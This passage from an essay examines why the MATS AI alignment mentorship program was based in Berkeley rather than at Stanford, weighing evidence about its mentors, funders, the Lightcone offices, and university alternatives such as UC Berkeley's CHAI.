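Rob Reich, who spoke at SERI's 2026 symposium, is also affiliated with the centre. He is a senior fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and studies the ethics of science and technology. In October 2026 he joined an advisory group that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had set up, and he will help guide the state's new AI safety framework (Pinney, 2026, *Professor Rob Reich to serve on Newsom’s AI advisory group*). The following month he held a conversation with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic in September. Coxon wants companies to develop AI more slowly because of the danger from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Grayson, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*).

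## Why the program settled in Berkeley and not at Stanford

Stanford already had a centre for AI safety when SERI opened, but MATS has never held a cohort at the university. SERI's organisers chose Berkeley for the summer of 2022 and do not seem to have published their reasons. Five explanations are plausible, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
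|---|---|
| The mentors worked elsewhere | No mentors at Stanford, and many in Berkeley |
| SERI's directors were not computer scientists | A university with an alignment group in computer science runs such a program itself |
| Outside money made a university unnecessary | Programs with outside money leave their universities |
| Student organisers graduate | The program moves after its founders leave |
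| Outsiders need housing, desks and quick admissions | Programs for outsiders leave campus, while programs for a university's own students stay |

### Where the mentors worked

Kidd and colleagues named six mentors for summer 2022, and SERI named 17 for the following winter. Four people were on both lists, so there were 19 mentors in all. The table shows where they worked around the time of each announcement.

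| Mentor | Cohort | Employer | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Both | MIRI | Berkeley |
| Beth Barnes | Both | Alignment Research Center | Berkeley |
| John Wentworth | Both | Independent | Probably Berkeley |
| Stuart Armstrong | Both | Aligned AI | Oxford |
| Alex Gray | Summer | Unclear | Unclear |
| Leo Gao | Summer | Unclear | Unclear |
| Nate Soares | Winter | MIRI | Berkeley |
| Vivek Hebbar | Winter | MIRI, with Soares | Berkeley |
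| Andrew Critch | Winter | Encultured AI and UC Berkeley | Berkeley |
| Alex Turner | Winter | UC Berkeley | Berkeley |
| Dan Hendrycks | Winter | Center for AI Safety | San Francisco |
| Richard Ngo | Winter | OpenAI | San Francisco |
| Jesse Clifton | Winter | Center on Long-Term Risk | London |
| Victoria Krakovna | Winter | DeepMind | London |
| Rebecca Gorman | Winter | Aligned AI | Oxford |
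| Owain Evans | Winter | Unclear | Oxford or Berkeley |
| Neel Nanda | Winter | Independent | Unclear |
| Quintin Pope | Winter | Oregon State University | Oregon |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Winter | Associate of MIRI | Israel |

None of the 19 was on the Stanford faculty. Two worked at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) describes Turner as a postdoctoral researcher there, and CHAI lists Critch as a part-time research scientist. Evans may have been a third. He is now a CHAI affiliate and runs a non-profit in Berkeley, but it is unclear when he moved from Oxford.

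The mentors were therefore outside Stanford, and only some of them were in Berkeley. Of the winter cohort's 17 mentors, seven worked in Berkeley, two in San Francisco, and at least six in England, Israel or Oregon. Armstrong had left Oxford University to found a company, according to MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022). AXRP (2023), Daniel Filan's podcast on alignment research, introduced Pope as a doctoral student at Oregon State. Most mentors planned to meet their scholars for only an hour or two a week, which they could do by video, so a mentor in Oxford could reach a scholar at Stanford as easily as one in Berkeley.

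The list of mentors also partly resulted from choosing Berkeley. Kidd found some of them by spending time at an office there, so a program at Stanford might have had a different list. The 2021 trial is better evidence because it took place before any cohort had met in Berkeley. Its only mentor, Hubinger, worked at MIRI, so the program's first connection to senior researchers was already through a Berkeley organization.

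### Whether computer scientists could have adopted it

SERI's directors were an epidemiologist and a historian of technology. They could support student research on pandemics or nuclear war, but neither ran a laboratory where an alignment researcher might work, whereas UC Berkeley had one.

CHAI opened in 2016 under Stuart Russell, a computer science professor and co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* describes a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch it. The founding group included two more computer scientists and a psychologist at UC Berkeley, and four professors at Cornell and the University of Michigan. Among other topics, they planned to study how an AI system could learn from text and video what people value, and how to give it goals such as "health" that nobody can fully define.

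Open Philanthropy hoped that a centre at a major university would attract new researchers and make safety an ordinary part of machine learning. It considered Russell more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority it knew of. But it gave only a 50% chance that, after two years, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

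An early brochure for the Stanford Center for AI Safety describes a team of four professors and their research groups. Two of the four, Clark Barrett and David Dill, specialised in formal verification, which was far from what Hubinger's scholars were doing. However, Barrett told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, that the centre cared about such risk as one aspect of safety (Future of Life Institute, *Clark Barrett*, undated). The centre might have been open to a proposal from SERI, but there is no sign that SERI made one.

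According to the Anchorage Daily News, Gabriel Mukobi, who started Stanford's student alignment group, told a reporter in 2023 that Stanford lagged behind UC Berkeley, where younger faculty were working on alignment. He wanted to make Stanford a hub for the field, so he had no reason to play down what it already had. In the same article, Paul Edwards said interest was growing among Stanford's faculty.

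The best evidence for this explanation is that CHAI runs a program similar to MATS. *CHAI internship applications are open (due Nov 13)* (2023) invited students, doctoral researchers and professional engineers, including international applicants, to spend 12 to 16 weeks on technical safety research. CHAI preferred interns to come to UC Berkeley, where it paid $5,000 a month, but also offered remote places at $3,500 a month. For one intake it listed seven mentors, one more than SERI had named in its call for summer 2022. According to *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*, interns work on a project with a mentor, and most projects lead to a workshop paper with the intern as first author.

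So a computer science group could have run a program the size of an early MATS cohort, but it is less clear that one could have run the later program. By summer 2025 MATS had 57 mentors, many from competing companies and institutes, and a professor's research group would have had little reason to organise most of their projects.

### What outside money made possible

MATS depended on outside donors from the beginning, but so did programs that stayed at universities. CHAI's launch grant came from MATS's main funder. SERI's summer fellows received stipends through BERI, the charity that also handled the first MATS grants, and their fellowship is now back on the Stanford campus.

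Outside money can even help a program stay in a university. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $403,890 to BERI, largely to hire contractors and part-time staff for CHAI. Russell's executive assistant works at CHAI but is a BERI employee. This kind of help lets professors keep their university posts while avoiding some of the university's paperwork.

MATS could afford to be independent of Stanford because its scholars' stipends came from elsewhere. In autumn 2022, SERI told applicants that it could not provide funding and that the Long-Term Future Fund would pay the stipends, so scholars would not have lost any Stanford money by working elsewhere. Some mentors did not depend on Stanford money either. ARM Fund's *Alexander Turner* records a $220,000 stipend for Turner, dated 1 January 2023, for a year of independent research. A researcher with that much support does not need a university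 salary, though he may still want colleagues nearby.

### Whether the founders' departure moved it

Student groups often fade when their organisers graduate, and MATS lost its founders quickly. By October 2022 Zhang was no longer among the winter cohort's organisers, and Warlop left soon after.

Zhang and Warlop chose Berkeley while they were still running MATS. The April 2022 call for applications, which they helped write, was already for a program in Berkeley.

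The founders' departure may explain why MATS did not return to Stanford. Kidd had never studied there, and Smith, who had, was working in Berkeley, so nobody still in charge had a strong reason to move the program an hour's drive south. SERI's summer fellowship also lost student organisers over the years, but Luby and Edwards remained at Stanford, and the fellowship eventually went back there. MATS had no professor in a similar position.

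### Desks, beds and quick decisions

In summer 2022 the organisers left only 15 days between the application deadline and the start of training, and they let mentors leave the program at any time. In the next cohort, they offered half-time places to very promising scholars with other commitments and let people with winter exams adjust their dates. The number of scholars nearly doubled between the summer and the winter, so the program needed many more beds and desks.

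A university can house summer visitors, but it usually needs to know how many are coming and what their status will be. BERI exists largely because of such difficulties. BERI reports that in its 2022 survey, a researcher it had helped called the usual procedures "incredibly painful or impossible". Open Philanthropy used similar language when it gave BERI $70,000 to take on more university groups in 2024. These are the opinions of a satisfied client and a donor, and neither measured how long Stanford would have taken to approve a program like MATS. BERI has worked for groups at UC Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford and MIT, so the problem was not unique to Stanford.

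SERI's summer fellowship is a better test of whether Berkeley was chosen for its alignment mentors. SERI held the 2022 fellowship there, in person, and opened it to people from outside Stanford. By 2026, under the same directors, the fellowship was open only to Stanford students and had moved back to campus. Fellows could study nuclear war or pandemics, for which being near MIRI was little help, so the location of alignment mentors cannot fully explain the choice of Berkeley in 2022. The participants' need for housing and offices explains it better.

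However, Lightcone's shared offices closed in those years, and the collapse of FTX removed a large source of money for this kind of work. SERI may have returned to campus because Berkeley had become too expensive, regardless of who its fellows were. The CHAI internship also shows that a university can admit outsiders and foreigners, though its start dates are flexible, so CHAI does not have to find dozens of rooms and desks for the same week.

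### The shared offices in Berkeley

Lightcone opened its offices in August 2021, shortly before the MATS trial, for people working on existential risk and related causes. SERI's summer fellowship could also rent space from WeWork in the same building. Habryka and Pace, who led the project, estimate in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) that 500 to 600 people used the offices in all. Rent cost $70,000 a month, food and drink about $35,000 and contractors about $5,000, or $1.3 million a year excluding Lightcone's staff time.

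Three organisations had their main office there: FAR, which does technical safety research; AI Impacts, which studies how AI may develop; and Encultured AI, which Critch ran while he was a MATS mentor. Scholars could meet possible employers at lunch. When Open Philanthropy made a grant for MATS in April 2022, it wrote that the grant was partly meant to connect scholars with the alignment researchers in Berkeley. A program at Stanford would have had to arrange travel to Berkeley for its scholars to meet them.

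Lightcone also expanded its offices for one MATS cohort and did not charge MATS for the work. A Lightcone staff member spent a couple of weeks adding and furnishing a second floor, hired another person to help run the offices, and later closed the floor when demand fell. Any university would have found it hard to match free desks, free meals and a landlord that wanted the program to succeed.

The people who provided all this were not sure it had been a good idea. Oliver Habryka, Lightcone's head, had begun to doubt that expanding the alignment and effective altruism communities was good for the world, and FTX's collapse strengthened those doubts. Ben Pace thought a four-day workshop would have been a better way to choose whom to support than bringing in many people for two and a half months, as MATS had done. He saw few new projects in the offices except among people who already knew each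 other well. He also thought people there did little to help one another develop, except in sessions run by Wentworth, a MATS mentor, and in some of the teamwork on shard theory, a theory of how values form developed by two other mentors, Pope and Turner.

Habryka had also heard from many alignment researchers that they thought more clearly away from Berkeley, although he did not know whether they got more done. If they did, the concentration of people that attracted MATS also had a drawback. Scholars who hear the same opinions at work, at dinner and at parties may find it harder to notice flaws in those opinions.

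The offices closed on 24 March 2023, late enough to avoid disrupting that winter's mentorships. Free space may have helped bring MATS to Berkeley, but the program stayed after losing it. For a later cohort, MATS paid Lightcone well over $100,000 to use two and a half buildings for two months, and in the winter of 2023–24 it used the whole of Lighthaven, Lightcone's new campus.

### Working outside the academic world

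A university gives researchers academic colleagues, a recognised position and some pressure to publish in peer-reviewed journals or at peer-reviewed conferences. MATS could do without much of this because alignment researchers had their own forums, where they published work and looked for people to hire.

Edwards disliked this arrangement because it bypassed academia and its expert review. Skipping that review is riskiest when readers share a writer's assumptions. Forum readers who already worry about rogue AI may catch other flaws in an argument but miss one in its first premise.

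A project from the summer 2022 cohort illustrates the case for publishing quickly. Thomas Larsen, one of Wentworth's scholars, and Eli Lifland wanted a guide to what each alignment group was doing. They could not find one, so they wrote *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022). They expected to get some things wrong and cited Cunningham's Law, the joke that the best way to get the right answer on the internet is to post the wrong one. They also warned that many of its opinions were first impressions that they might easily change.

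This worked at least once, when Larsen admitted in the comments to knowing little about DeepMind's current alignment work and an employee there replied with a list of what the teams had done since late 2020. An academic journal would have taken months to review the guide, which might have been out of date by then, and its reviewers might not have known what DeepMind was doing either. Quick publication suits a survey like this because mistakes do little harm and the people who can correct them are likely to read it. A long theoretical argument may need a reader who will spend a week checking it, and such readers rarely turn up in comment sections.

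In August 2022, a forum user published a post urging others to put their work on arXiv, where academics share papers before formal publication. The post received 159 points and 45 comments.

The separation from universities was never complete. CHAI listed Pope and Turner's essay on shard theory among its own research, although they had published it on the AI Alignment Forum. They proposed that human values are influences on decisions, built up by experience and activated by particular situations. If a friend's smile feels rewarding, for example, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. Over time this produces a "shard" that favours friendship when friends are around.

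The winter 2022–23 cohort also produced papers that academics used, although MATS had left Stanford and no university ran the program. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, by Nina Panickssery and colleagues, including Turner and Hubinger, presents a way to change a language model's behaviour without retraining it. The researchers collected pairs of examples, one showing a behaviour such as making up facts and the other not showing it. They recorded the model's internal activity on both and averaged the differences. Adding the result to the model's activity while it writes makes the behaviour more likely, and subtracting it makes the behaviour less likely. The paper has 671 citations, according to MATS.

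### UC Berkeley did not house MATS either

The strongest objection to blaming Stanford is that UC Berkeley, which is next door to MATS, did not take the program in. MATS sometimes supports mentors based there, but it is not formally part of the university and cannot give its scholars student cards. When the second cohort arrived, CHAI had been open at UC Berkeley for more than five years and had computer scientists who studied alignment, money from the same donor and experience with outside interns. If MATS had needed only a sympathetic computer science group, CHAI would have been the obvious candidate.

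The organisers may never have asked Stanford to host the program. By 2022 BERI was paying their bills and Lightcone was providing office space, so they had little to gain from joining a university. The case may therefore show that universities in general, though able to support a few interns, a course or a fellowship for their own students for years, are much less suited to a program that doubles in size within months, takes most of its mentors from elsewhere and awards no degree. Stanford would probably have been a poor fit even if Luby and Edwards had been computer scientists.

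Another possibility is that SERI never meant to keep MATS. It helped students at Cambridge set up their own existential risk group, and its organisers wanted alignment theorists to form a self-sustaining community. By October 2022 they called MATS a joint initiative of SERI and BERI, with support from Lightcone and the London company Conjecture. So SERI had already given up sole ownership, and there is no sign that it tried to regain it.

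But nobody at SERI seems to have announced such a plan. In April 2022 the organisers still hoped to run more cohorts that autumn and winter, and they put SERI's name on the program. If they had intended from the start to give up the program, they could have given it a separate name. They probably wanted MATS to succeed and did not much mind who owned it, which made Berkeley an easy choice.
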